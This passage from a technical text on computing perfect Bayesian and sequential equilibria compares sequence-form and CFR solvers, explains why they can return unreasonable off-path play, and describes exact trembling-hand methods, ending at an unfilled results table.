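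The same construction works for several definitions of PBE. If Γ has a suitable Nash equilibrium, filling the blanks with it and deriving the beliefs in Γ from its strategies gives a sequential equilibrium of the whole game. The given strategies can therefore be completed to a sequential equilibrium exactly when they can be completed to a subgame perfect one. Simple PBE, Bonanno's PBE and PBE with strategic independence lie between subgame perfect and sequential equilibrium in strictness, so the problem is NP-hard for them too. The argument doesn't apply to weak PBE, which allows beliefs in Γ that contradict the strategies there.

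If both plans give every sequence positive probability, they determine behaviour at every information set, and converting them into behaviour strategies takes only division. Otherwise, a solution that others are meant to check should include behaviour strategies at every information set, along with the beliefs.

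## Why a Nash solver does not return a perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Several programs compute a Nash equilibrium from a game tree, but there may be no beliefs that would make the answer a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the entry game, for example, a program can return (Out, Fight), even though Fight is a bad choice under every belief. Such answers are possible because of how the two standard methods, the sequence form and counterfactual regret minimization, represent a game and measure error.

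### The sequence form

The oldest way to solve a game tree is to list every pure strategy of every player in a table, but the table quickly becomes too large. Von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, mentions a simplified poker game in which a player with 13 information sets has 8,192 pure strategies. Behaviour strategies need far fewer numbers, but expected payoffs then contain products of a player's own probabilities. If a player bets with probability b and later calls with probability c, the payoff from doing both is multiplied by bc, so the problem is no longer linear even when the opponent's strategy is fixed.

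The sequence form replaces each of these products with a single variable. A sequence lists one player's own actions along a path from the root, and the variable x(s) is the probability that the player makes all the choices in sequence s. The poker player with 13 information sets and two actions at each has only 27 sequences, including the empty one. These probabilities make up the player's realization plan, which must satisfy simple linear equations. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each information set the probabilities of the continuations add up to the probability of the sequence that led there. For example,

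x(bet) = x(bet, call) + x(bet, fold).

If x and y are the two players' realization plans, their expected payoffs are xᵀAy and xᵀBy. The matrices A and B contain the payoffs for each pair of sequences that ends the game, multiplied by the chance probabilities.

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games*, used this representation to write the Nash equilibria of a two-player game as the solutions of a small linear complementarity problem. The problem assigns a value to each information set and a slack to each sequence. The slack is the value of the information set where the sequence's last action is taken, minus what the sequence earns directly and minus the values of the player's next information sets. A solution must satisfy three conditions:

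- Both realization plans satisfy their linear equations.
- No slack is negative, so no sequence does better than the stated values.
- Every sequence has either probability zero or slack zero, so players use only optimal sequences.

In the entry game, let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities of In1 and In2, and let v be the value at player 2's information set. The slack is v + x₁ + x₂ for Fight and v − x₂ for Accommodate. If player 1 stays out, x₁ and x₂ are zero and both slacks equal v, so setting v = 0 satisfies player 2's conditions for any mixture of Fight and Accommodate. The payoffs that make Fight a bad choice have no effect because the sequence form multiplies them by zero.

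Lemke's algorithm, published in 1965, finds one solution. It adds a variable z₀, which in von Stengel's version is the weight on a starting plan chosen for each player. At z₀ = 1, each player responds only to the opponent's starting plan. The algorithm then moves through a series of solutions in which the players' own responses gradually replace the starting plans. At each step, one variable enters the solution and another leaves. If a sequence's slack leaves, its probability enters next, and vice versa. When z₀ reaches zero, the remaining plans form a Nash equilibrium. The number of steps is exponential in the worst case, but the method is reputed to work well in practice.

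### Counterfactual regret minimization

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) approximates an equilibrium through repeated play. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, developed it for poker games that were too large for the earlier methods. In each round, the algorithm compares every action at every information set with the current strategy there. It multiplies the difference by the counterfactual reach π₋ᵢ(I), which is the probability that chance and the other players would lead play to I if player i did everything possible to get there. The running total for action a is

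R(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢᵗ(I) · [payoff from a at I − payoff from σᵗ at I], summed over rounds t.

The payoffs are averages over the nodes of I, with each node weighted by the probability that chance and the other players lead to it. The next strategy is set by regret matching, which plays actions in proportion to their positive totals, or with equal probability if no total is positive. For example, if three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

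CFR reports an average strategy instead of the last one. At each information set, it weights a round by πᵢᵗ(I), the probability that player i's own choices in that round would lead to I:

σ̄(a | I) = Σ πᵢᵗ(I) · σᵗ(a | I) / Σ πᵢᵗ(I).

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive average regrets at each information set. With regret matching, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form a Nash equilibrium to within 2ε. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two billion rounds in less than 14 days on four processors, using a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em with about 1.6 trillion game states.

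### Missing and arbitrary play off the path

Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, give an example of a sequence-form solver returning a strange strategy. In their game, player 1 can either end the game or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Player 1 should end the game. The solution from the game-theory program Gambit had player 1 do so, but it also had player 2 guess "ace of spades" with certainty if asked. That guess is worth about $19 on average, while guessing that the card is not the ace of spades is worth about $981.

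The answer is a correct Nash equilibrium, because player 2 never gets to guess. But a program that follows it will waste the opportunity if a real opponent mistakenly offers the money, as Farina (2021) points out in *Sequential irrationality and Nash equilibrium refinements*. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer noticed this kind of behavior in their own game-solving software in 1997. They described a player who is sure of winning $1 and may still play for the $1 after the opponent's mistake creates a chance to win $10,000.

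Excluding dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, does not solve the problem. Guessing the ace is dominated in the original game. Miltersen and Sørensen therefore add a final move in which player 1 may give player 2 another $1,000 after a wrong guess. Guessing the ace is then no longer dominated, because player 2 would do better with that guess if player 1 gave the money only when it was wrong. Sequential rationality still excludes it, since player 1 has no reason to give the money.

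A realization plan also leaves a player's behavior undefined at information sets that the player's own earlier choices rule out. In *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (2007), Miltersen and Sørensen note that any choice at these sets will do for Nash equilibrium, so a Nash solver can pick one arbitrarily. For a perfect Bayesian equilibrium the choices matter, and deciding whether suitable ones exist can be NP-hard.

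CFR always specifies an action, but its two weights can make that action arbitrary off the path of play. In one example game, player 1 stops or continues. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses d or e, and after e, player 1 chooses g or b. Both players see every move, so beliefs play no role.

| Moves | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 0 |
| Continue, d | 0 | 1 |
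| Continue, e, g | 1 | 3 |
| Continue, e, b | 0 | −3 |

By backward induction, player 1 should choose g at the end, so player 2 should choose e, and player 1 should stop at the start. Suppose CFR begins with equal probabilities on all actions at every decision point and updates both players at the same time. In the first round, player 1 does better by stopping than by continuing and better with g than with b, while player 2 does better with d than with e. Regret matching therefore selects stop, d and g for the second round.

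From then on, player 1 always stops, so the counterfactual reach of player 2's decision is zero and the regrets there no longer change. Player 2 keeps choosing d for a payoff of 1, although e would now lead to g and a payoff of 3.

The average strategy has a different defect. Player 1's own choices lead toward the last decision with probability 1/2 in the first round and zero in every later round, so the average at that decision counts only the first round, when player 1 chose g and b with equal probability. However long CFR runs, it returns this equal mix, even though the payoffs of g and b are 1 and 0.

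The average strategies still converge to a Nash equilibrium because player 1's probability of stopping approaches 1. CFR's weights work for Nash equilibrium because its definition also ignores losses at decisions that play never reaches.

### Small ex-ante regret can hide large local regret

The problem also arises when an information set is reached with small positive probability. In the entry game, suppose player 1 chooses In1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays out, while player 2 plans to fight. Player 1 loses 1 by entering, so player 1's ex-ante regret is 0.001. Switching to Accommodate would raise player 2's payoff after In1 from −1 to 0, so player 2's ex-ante regret is also 0.001. Most solvers would accept this as a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium.

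Player 2's local regret is the amount they could gain by changing their action after seeing player 1 enter. Bayes' rule requires player 2 to believe that player 1 chose In1. Fight then yields −1 and Accommodate yields 0, so the local regret is 1, a thousand times the ex-ante regret.

More generally, let Lᵢ(I) be player i's local regret at an information set with positive reach probability, using the belief given by Bayes' rule. The player could improve by changing only the action at I, so

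Regᵢ(σ) ≥ r(I, σ) · Lᵢ(I), and therefore Lᵢ(I) ≤ Regᵢ(σ) / r(I, σ).

Ex-ante regret bounds local regret only after we divide it by the reach probability, so local regret can be large even when ex-ante regret is small. If the reach probability is zero, ex-ante regret gives no bound.

The guarantee in the other direction is much better. Zinkevich and colleagues' bound, applied to a single strategy profile, gives

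Regᵢ(σ) ≤ Σ π₋ᵢ(I) · Lᵢ(I), summed over player i's information sets,

provided that the beliefs follow from the other players' strategies wherever those strategies and chance could lead to I. Since π₋ᵢ(I) is never more than 1, small local regrets at every information set ensure a small ex-ante regret, although many small terms can add up. An approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium is therefore also an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the converse can fail badly.

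One response is to force players to make mistakes, so that play reaches every information set with positive probability. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2017) adds such mistakes to a variant of CFR for zero-sum games. A bad choice at any information set then lowers the player's expected payoff, but the solver may need extreme accuracy to correct it.

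If play reaches an information set only after three successive mistakes, each with probability 0.01, the reach probability is 0.01³ = 0.000001. Guaranteeing a local regret of at most 0.01 there requires an ex-ante regret of at most 0.00000001. A solver that stops at an ex-ante regret of 0.01 would have to reduce it by a factor of a million. CFR's general regret bound after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so guaranteeing that reduction through the bound alone would require a trillion times as many rounds. CFR often converges faster than its bound guarantees, but less probable mistakes or longer sequences of them make the requirement stricter.

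None of this matters to someone who wants only an approximate Nash equilibrium. A loss of 1 that occurs once in a thousand games averages 0.001 per game, and ex-ante regret measures this average loss.

### Why working backward becomes circular

In a game with perfect information, a solver can avoid these difficulties by starting at the end of the tree. It finds the best last action, replaces that decision with the resulting payoffs, and moves back one step. Each decision node starts a subgame, so its solution does not depend on how play reached it.

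Hidden information removes this starting point. In the beer-quiche game, the receiver moves last and should fight a beer drinker only if the sender is likely enough to be weak. That likelihood depends on which types drink beer, and each type chooses its breakfast by considering how the receiver will respond. In general, later play depends on beliefs, which depend on earlier play, which in turn depends on later play.

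Researchers who compute equilibria of multi-period games often call this circularity the main difficulty. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, trace it to signaling, in which a player's action reveals private information that matters to others. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, describe a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a single fixed point in strategies and beliefs over the whole game. They note that no universal algorithm splits this problem into smaller ones by time period. Strategies and beliefs also depend on the history of play, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game.

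A solver can work backward if beliefs do not depend on strategies. Suppose chance redraws each firm's private cost independently every period. A firm's action may reveal its current cost, but its rivals learn nothing about future costs from it. More generally, Ouyang and colleagues explain that without signaling, a solver can calculate the beliefs first and then work backward to find the strategies.

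With signaling, a solver can instead work backward for every belief the players might hold. In the beer-quiche game, it would first find that the receiver defers when the probability of a weak sender is below 1/2 and fights when it is above 1/2. It would then look for a sender strategy that is optimal given these responses and produces the beliefs that justify them. The algorithm of Vasal and colleagues does this for games with many periods. It works backward to find strategies for every possible shared belief, then forward from the actual starting belief, updating by Bayes' rule.

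This breaks a large circular problem into smaller ones, but each period still has a circular problem, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The method finds only equilibria in which players base their actions on a shared public belief and their own current type, and such equilibria exist only under certain conditions. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, apply a similar approach to auctions with several rounds. To make the number of beliefs finite, they divide the bidders' possible values into ranges and require each bidder to bid the same amount throughout a range. They must also choose how beliefs change after an unexpected bid.

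Nash equilibrium is also circular, because each player's strategy must be a best response to the others'. Hidden information prevents a Nash solver from working backward, just as it does for perfect Bayesian equilibrium. But the linear complementarity problem covers the whole tree at once and contains no beliefs. A solver for perfect Bayesian equilibrium must also find beliefs at information sets where the strategies do not determine them.

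### Why beliefs cannot be fixed in advance

Fixing off-path beliefs before looking for strategies can make the problem impossible to solve, even when the game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This can happen with a simple rule, such as giving equal probability to every node in an unreached information set, even though the rule removes the circular dependence between beliefs and strategies.

A small change to the beer-quiche game shows this. The sender is still weak with probability 0.1 and has the same payoffs. The receiver now gets 2 for fighting a weak sender, 3 for deferring to a strong one, and 0 otherwise. If w is the receiver's belief that the sender is weak, fighting gives an expected payoff of 2w and deferring gives 3(1 − w), so fighting is optimal only if w is at least 0.6.

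Now suppose the receiver's belief after an unused breakfast must be 50-50. The receiver will then always defer after that breakfast, because 0.5 is below 0.6. Every possible sender strategy fails:

- **Both types choose beer.** The receiver's belief after beer is 0.1, so the receiver defers and the weak type gets 2. The receiver would also defer after quiche, so the weak type switches and gets 3.
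- **Both types choose quiche.** The receiver defers after quiche, which gives the strong type 2. The receiver would also defer after beer, so the strong type switches and gets 3.
- **The two types choose different breakfasts.** As in the original game, the weak type gains by copying the strong one.
- **The strong type randomizes.** This still requires more fighting after beer than after quiche. But only strong senders would drink beer, so the receiver would never fight after it.
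- **The weak type randomizes.** The receiver would again have to fight after beer with probability 1/2. That now requires a belief of exactly 0.6, but Bayes' rule gives at most 0.1.

Both types still cannot randomize at once, so no equilibrium satisfies the 50-50 rule.

The game has perfect Bayesian equilibria if the belief can vary. In one of them, both types drink beer, and the receiver believes that a quiche eater is weak with probability 0.8. The receiver defers after beer and fights after quiche, so the weak type would get 1 from quiche instead of 2 from beer. The strong type already gets its maximum payoff of 3.

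In the original game, the 50-50 rule happens to work because the receiver is indifferent between fighting and deferring at a belief of 1/2, so it can fight often enough to prevent a switch. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes that indifference, and the rule fails. Using the prior as the off-path belief fails in both versions.

A different fixed number does not solve the problem for all games. A rule that always puts probability 0.8 on the first type listed works here if that is the weak type. If the strong type comes first, the same rule puts only 0.2 on the weak type, and no equilibrium satisfies it. The right belief depends on the payoffs and on the equilibrium it must support. This matters in practice because PBE-CFR, Konicki and colleagues' algorithm for larger games, divides probability equally among the most plausible nodes of an unreached information set.

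Nash equilibrium doesn't have this difficulty, because it requires no beliefs. The two strategies in the beer equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium whatever the receiver might think about a quiche eater.

### Bayes' rule near zero

A solver might instead start with strategies that reach every information set through occasional mistakes, calculate beliefs by Bayes' rule, and gradually remove the mistakes. But Bayes' rule divides one reach probability by another, and the resulting belief can change abruptly as both approach zero.

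In the altered entry game, fighting after In1 gives player 2 a payoff of +1 instead of −1, so Fight is optimal if player 2 assigns probability at least 2/3 to In1. If player 1 chooses In1 with probability 0.000001 and otherwise stays out, player 2 is certain of In1 after an entry and should fight. If player 1 instead chooses In2 with probability 0.000001 and otherwise stays out, player 2 is certain of In2 after an entry and should accommodate. The two strategies are almost identical, but they lead to opposite beliefs and responses.

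An algorithm's strategies can therefore converge even if its beliefs do not. If player 1 plays In1 with probability 1/k in odd-numbered rounds k and In2 with probability 1/k in even-numbered rounds, and otherwise plays Out, the strategy approaches Out, but player 2's belief that player 1 chose In1 keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

We can avoid the division by writing Bayes' rule as

μ(h | I) · r(I, σ) = r(h, σ).

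This equation has no discontinuity, but it reduces to 0 = 0 when play does not reach I, so every belief satisfies it. A solver therefore still needs a separate consistency condition for beliefs off the equilibrium path.

The division also undermines the averaging that CFR depends on. Suppose player 1 chooses In1 with probability 0.5 in the first round and In2 with probability 0.01 in the second, staying out otherwise. Player 2's belief in In1 is 1 in the first round and 0 in the second. The payoffs in the altered game, conditional on entry, are as follows.

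| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1 | 0 |
| Second round | −1 | 1 |
| Simple average of the two rounds | 0 | 0.5 |
| Against player 1's average strategy | 0.96 | 0.02 |

Player 1's average strategy chooses In1 with probability 0.25 and In2 with probability 0.005, so after an entry player 2 should assign probability 0.25/0.255, or about 0.98, to In1. This makes Fight much better than Accommodate. The simple average favors Accommodate, but CFR's weights correctly favor Fight here because they count the first round 50 times as heavily as the second.

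Because of its reach weights, CFR neglects decisions that play rarely reaches. PBE-CFR drops these weights, but then low regret averaged over the rounds does not guarantee low regret for the average strategy, so the original argument for CFR's convergence does not apply.

Nash equilibrium avoids the discontinuity because it evaluates strategies by their expected payoffs at the start of the game. In the sequence form, these payoffs are linear in each player's realization plan, so a tiny change in one player's plan changes every strategy's payoff only slightly. The best response can still jump, but only between strategies with nearly equal expected payoffs at the start of the game.

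### What is lost outside zero-sum games

Both Nash and perfect Bayesian equilibria are also harder to compute when the game is not zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, and equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so a solver can find each player's strategy with a separate linear program whose size is proportional to that of the game tree. In other two-player games, the solver has to find both strategies together by solving a linear complementarity problem.

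The following coordination game shows why. Two players choose X or Y at the same time, and the table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: X | Player 2: Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: X | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Y | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Both (X, X) and (Y, Y) are Nash equilibria. If one program calculates player 1's strategy from (Y, Y) and another calculates player 2's from (X, X), player 1 chooses Y, player 2 chooses X, and both get nothing.

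Solving parts of a larger game separately causes a similar problem. Suppose player 1 can either take a payoff of 2 or enter the coordination game, which is worth 3 to player 1 if the players coordinate on Y and 1 if they coordinate on X. The coordination game then has no single value that a solver can pass back to the earlier decision. A solver can choose one equilibrium, but the choice changes the solution of the whole game, because player 1 should enter if the equilibrium is Y and take the 2 if it is X. If the same situation arises in several places, the choices also have to be compatible.

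Beliefs make a backward calculation harder because a small change in belief can cause a large jump in the payoff it uses for the sender's decision. In the original beer-quiche game, the receiver's best response changes from deferring to fighting as the belief w passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both responses give the receiver the same expected payoff, but the sender's payoff differs by 2 between them.

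In a zero-sum game, if the receiver is indifferent between two actions, both also give the sender the same expected payoff, averaged over the sender's types. The value of the game therefore changes continuously with the belief. *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (2018) reports that proofs that backward methods have solutions in zero-sum games with asymmetric information rely on this continuity. The paper leaves open whether similar methods work when the players' private information is correlated.

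CFR also loses its guarantee of finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players of the coordination game alternate between (X, X) and (Y, Y). Each gets 2 per round on average, and neither could get more than 1.5 by always choosing one action, so neither has any regret. But each player's average strategy is to choose X and Y with probability 1/2 each. If they follow these strategies independently, they often choose different actions, and each gets only 1 on average. Player 1 could then get 1.5 by always choosing Y, so the average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

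The guarantee holds in zero-sum games because one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so the payoffs they received during the rounds cancel when we add their regrets. The remaining sum depends only on the average strategies, so low regret means that neither player can gain much by departing from them. In general-sum games, the payoffs do not cancel, and the players may do well only because their choices are correlated from round to round.

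*Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) cites Nick Abou Risk and Duane Szafron's demonstration that CFR may not converge to a Nash equilibrium in such games. It gives theoretical evidence that CFR still eliminates strictly dominated actions, which may help explain why CFR's strategies can be useful in them.

Low regret does guarantee an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. In the coordination game, one example is playing (X, X) half the time and (Y, Y) half the time. The players need a shared signal to do this, whereas Nash and perfect Bayesian equilibrium require them to randomize independently.

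Even with a shared signal, CFR may leave players with a reason to change strategy during the game. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) tested this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same item. After choosing, player 1 could earn a small bonus by correctly predicting whether player 2 had played rock. Under CFR's play, player 1 could gain by following the recommended strategy for a while and then departing from it, and this gain did not keep shrinking as CFR ran longer. In a general-sum game, CFR's average strategies may not even form a Nash equilibrium, so changing how it treats unreached information sets would not be enough to guarantee a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

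## Computing an equilibrium exactly

Exact methods avoid the 0/0 problem off the path by requiring every player to choose every action with at least some small probability. Play can then reach every information set, so Bayes' rule determines every belief. The methods find an equilibrium of this constrained game, and the solution is the limit of its strategies and beliefs as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

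Setting a minimum probability for each action, unlike fixing beliefs in advance, always leaves the game with a Nash equilibrium, because a player who would gain from an action can still choose it more often than the minimum, and the beliefs then adjust. As the minimums shrink, some sequence of these equilibria converges.

The limit is a sequential equilibrium, and therefore a PBE under all the definitions for finite games above. Its beliefs are limits of Bayesian beliefs under fully mixed strategies, as Kreps and Wilson's consistency rule requires. In the changed game, players give an action more than its minimum probability only if no alternative at that information set has a higher believed utility. Believed utility changes continuously with strategies and beliefs, so every action that keeps positive probability in the limit is still optimal. Consistent beliefs are pre-consistent, so checking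 single actions is enough to show that each player's whole strategy is optimal at every information set.

### The size of the mistakes matters

In the following game, player 1 chooses Out, A or B. If player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 replies with F or C without seeing which of the two it was. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | F | C |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
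| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 stays out in every equilibrium. Staying out gives player 1 a payoff of 2, while B gives at most 1, so player 1 never chooses B. If player 1 chose A with positive probability, player 2 would be certain after an entry that player 1 had chosen A and would reply with F, which would leave player 1 with 0.

Let f be the probability of F. A pays player 1 an expected 3(1 − f), so staying out is optimal only if f is at least 1/3. If player 2 believes with probability μ that an entrant chose A, F pays μ and C pays 1 − μ. There are three cases:

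- If μ is above 1/2, player 2 chooses F for certain, which keeps player 1 out.
- If μ is exactly 1/2, player 2 is indifferent, and any f from 1/3 to 1 gives an equilibrium.
- If μ is below 1/2, player 2 chooses C for certain. Player 1 would then enter with A, so there is no equilibrium.

Now suppose player 1 must choose A with probability at least ε and B with probability at least ε², which is much smaller. Player 1 keeps B at its minimum. Player 2's belief in A is then at least ε/(ε + ε²) = 1/(1 + ε), which is close to 1, so player 2 chooses F with the highest probability allowed. A then gives player 1 a payoff close to zero, so player 1 keeps A at its minimum too. As ε goes to zero, the probability of F and player 2's belief in A both go to 1.

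Swapping the two minimums changes the solution. If player 1 kept A at ε² and B at ε, player 2 would believe in B and reply with C, so player 1 would want to choose A. But if player 1 chose A often, player 2 would reply with F. In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses A and B with probability ε each. Player 2's belief μ is then 1/2, and player 2 chooses F with probability f = 1/3, which makes player 1 indifferent between A and Out. Both values stay the same in the limit.

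If the two minimums are equal and player 1 chooses each entry with its minimum probability, player 2's belief is 1/2. Any f from 1/3 up to its maximum therefore gives an equilibrium of the changed game.

Player 1 stays out in all these solutions, so both players always get 2. In other games, the relative size of the mistakes affects payoffs. One example is the original beer-quiche game when each type must choose each breakfast with probability at least ε. In the quiche equilibrium, weak senders would lose by switching to beer, so they drink it only with probability ε. Strong senders drink it at least as often, so a beer drinker is weak with probability at most 0.1. The receiver then defers after beer, and strong senders switch to it. Equal minimums therefore rule out the quiche equilibrium.

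They leave one version of the beer equilibrium, in which the receiver fights after quiche half the time. If the minimum on beer is instead ε for weak senders and ε² for strong ones, almost everyone who drinks beer by mistake is weak, so the receiver fights after beer and the quiche equilibrium survives. A solver's rule for mistakes can therefore determine which equilibrium it finds, even if its user never thought about mistakes.

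### Two kinds of perfect equilibrium

Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria in which every action at every information set has a positive minimum probability, as these minimums go to zero. Players therefore allow for mistakes by everyone, including their own later mistakes.

In Eric van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, from 1984, players allow for the other players' mistakes but not for their own future ones. Miltersen and Sørensen define it using plans that fix one action at an information set I and at each later information set of the player who moves there. A fully mixed strategy profile is ε-quasi-perfect if, at every information set I, any plan whose actions all have probability above ε is at least as good from I onward as every other plan, given the other players' strategies. A quasi-perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

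A one-player game shows how extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibria differ. The player can take a safe action that pays 0 or a risky one that leads to a second choice, between 0 and a loss of 1,000. A player who makes no mistakes is indifferent between the two actions. In an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, the player always chooses the safe action, because the risky one creates a small chance of losing 1,000 by mistake. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the player may choose either.

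An extensive-form perfect equilibrium need not be quasi-perfect, and a quasi-perfect equilibrium need not be extensive-form perfect. Miltersen and Sørensen cite a two-player voting game by Jean-François Mertens in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a dominated strategy. In two-player games, a quasi-perfect equilibrium never uses one. In the game with Out, A and B, the two concepts agree because each player has only one information set and so has no future mistakes of their own to consider.

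Both concepts are stricter than sequential equilibrium. Miltersen and Sørensen give an example from a three-card poker game with an ace, a king and a queen. In the strategies computed by a Nash solver, player 1 checked with the ace and then only called when player 2 bet. Player 1 held the best card, but raising seemed to gain nothing because player 2 was never expected to call a raise. These strategies fit a sequential equilibrium. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, however, player 1 must raise, because player 2 might call by mistake.

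Either concept is enough for a user who needs only a PBE, provided that the solver also reports the limiting beliefs. Such a solver may never find some sequential equilibria, but Cao and Dang cite a 1994 result by Lawrence Blume and William Zame that sequential and extensive-form perfect equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs.

### Keeping the mistakes as a symbol

In 1996, Richard McKelvey and Andrew McLennan conjectured that some generalization of the sequence form would be the natural way to compute sequential equilibria. Miltersen and Sørensen confirmed this for two-player games. They published the zero-sum version in 2006 and the details of the general-sum version in 2010.

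The general-sum algorithm starts from the sequence form, with its probability x(s) for each sequence s, and works as follows:

1. Require x(s) to be at least ε to the power of the number of actions in s. A sequence of three actions, for example, has a minimum of ε³.
2. Write the linear complementarity problem for a Nash equilibrium with these minimums. Each sequence must now be either optimal or at its minimum, where previously it had to be either optimal or unused.
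3. Solve the problem with Lemke's algorithm, treating ε as a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive number.
4. Divide the resulting sequence probabilities to get the probability of each action, and only then let ε go to zero.
5. Calculate the beliefs from the same expressions by Bayes' rule, and take their limits too.

The minimums change only the constants in the problem, not the coefficients of the unknowns. Lemke's algorithm therefore runs much as before, except that some of the numbers it compares are polynomials in ε. It compares two polynomials by their coefficients at the lowest power of ε where those coefficients differ. For example, it treats 3ε + 100ε² as smaller than 4ε because 3 is less than 4, which is correct for every positive ε below 0.01. The algorithm breaks exact ties with even smaller perturbations, which it leaves out of the final solution.

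The order in step 4 is essential. Suppose a player's solution has

x(bet) = ε, x(bet, call) = ε − ε² and x(bet, fold) = ε².

Dividing before taking limits gives a probability of 1 − ε for calling after a bet, which goes to 1. Taking limits first would make all three numbers zero and leave the player's later action undefined. Each action probability and each belief is a ratio of polynomials that stays between 0 and 1, so it always has a limit.

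Minimum probabilities on whole sequences, unlike those on single actions, give a quasi-perfect equilibrium. In the one-player example, the sequence "risky, lose 1,000" has a minimum probability of ε² however often the player takes the risky action. A player who takes that action more often can make the second mistake proportionally less often, so taking the risk doesn't increase the expected loss.

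In the game with Out, A and B, both entries have length one and therefore the same minimum. Player 2 is indifferent, but Lemke's algorithm stops only at corner solutions, so it returns either f = 1/3 or f = 1.

The method gives an exact probability for every action at every information set. However, it works only for two players, and Lemke's algorithm may still take exponentially many steps.

Zero-sum games require only a linear program, which Miltersen and Sørensen also show how to solve in polynomial time. They replace the symbol ε with the number

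ε* = 1 / (2 · nⁿ⁺¹ · V²ⁿ⁺¹),

where n is the number of equations and V is the largest coefficient. This is small enough that the same set of variables stays optimal for every smaller ε. But with only ten equations and coefficients no larger than 10, ε* is already 5 × 10⁻³³. They call the method impractical and recommend the symbolic version for actual use, although its worst case is exponential.

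Their first implementation, for zero-sum games, took 6 seconds to solve the three-card poker game, which has 91 positions. Gambit's routine for sequential equilibria took 75 seconds.

### Minimums on single actions

Farina and Gatti, in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games* (2017), dealt with the other kind of mistake. If action a follows sequence s, they require

x(sa) ≥ ε · x(s),

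which means that the player chooses a with probability at least ε whenever it is available. This condition multiplies an unknown by ε, so ε now appears in the coefficients of the problem instead of its constants. Solving such a problem symbolically is much harder, because the expressions can grow at every step.

Farina and Gatti therefore use a number for ε while searching and a symbol only at the end:

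1. Calculate a sufficiently small number ε* from the size of the game and its payoffs.
2. Run Lemke's algorithm with ε = ε*.
3. Record the final basis, which is the set of variables that the solution allows to be nonzero.
4. Write the solution for that basis as a function of ε, and let ε go to zero.

This works because the basis is valid as long as certain ratios of polynomials in ε are nonnegative. If the coefficients are whole numbers no larger than m in absolute value, such a ratio can't change sign between 0 and 1/(2m). For the polynomial 1 − 100ε, for instance, m is 100, so the bound rules out a sign change below 0.005, and the sign changes at 0.01. A basis that is valid at ε* is therefore valid for every smaller ε.

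ε* is extremely small, but it can be written with polynomially many digits, so each step of Lemke's algorithm still takes polynomial time. The number of steps can be exponential in general-sum games. For zero-sum games, a linear program replaces Lemke's algorithm, and the whole method takes polynomial time.

The published procedure sets ε to zero in the realization plans, which loses the actions at information sets that a player's own strategy avoids. Before taking the limit, a program that has to return a PBE should divide the sequence probabilities, as Miltersen and Sørensen do, and calculate the beliefs. Farina and Gatti use equal minimums for simplicity but note that the results extend to minimums that are different polynomials in ε for different actions. Polynomials are enough to reach any extensive-form perfect equilibrium, so a user can in principle choose among equilibria by choosing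 the minimums.

The method is also useful without the last step, because with a fixed ε it finds a Nash equilibrium for players who cannot fully control their actions, such as robots that sometimes make the wrong movement.

### Solving games with tens of thousands of nodes

Both approaches were slow in practice. *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* (Farina, Gatti and Sandholm, 2018) tests them on two-player zero-sum games and develops a faster method for such games.

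Their method starts with a fairly large ε, such as 1/10, and solves the linear program. It then checks whether the basis would stay optimal as ε goes to zero. If so, it takes the limit and stops; otherwise, it halves ε and tries again. The check expands each optimality condition in powers of ε and uses the sign of the first nonzero coefficient. For example, a condition that begins 3ε − 500ε² holds for every sufficiently small ε. The number of rounds and the time per round are both polynomial in the size of the game.

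The table gives average times over 50 runs. Leduc poker is a small poker game with two betting rounds, and in Goofspiel the players bid cards for a series of prizes. The "symbolic" column is for Miltersen and Sørensen's method, and the "tiny ε" column is for the approach that calculates a safe number in advance.

| Game | Nodes | Nash | Quasi-perfect, symbolic | Quasi-perfect, tiny ε | Quasi-perfect, new method | Extensive-form perfect, new method |
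|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
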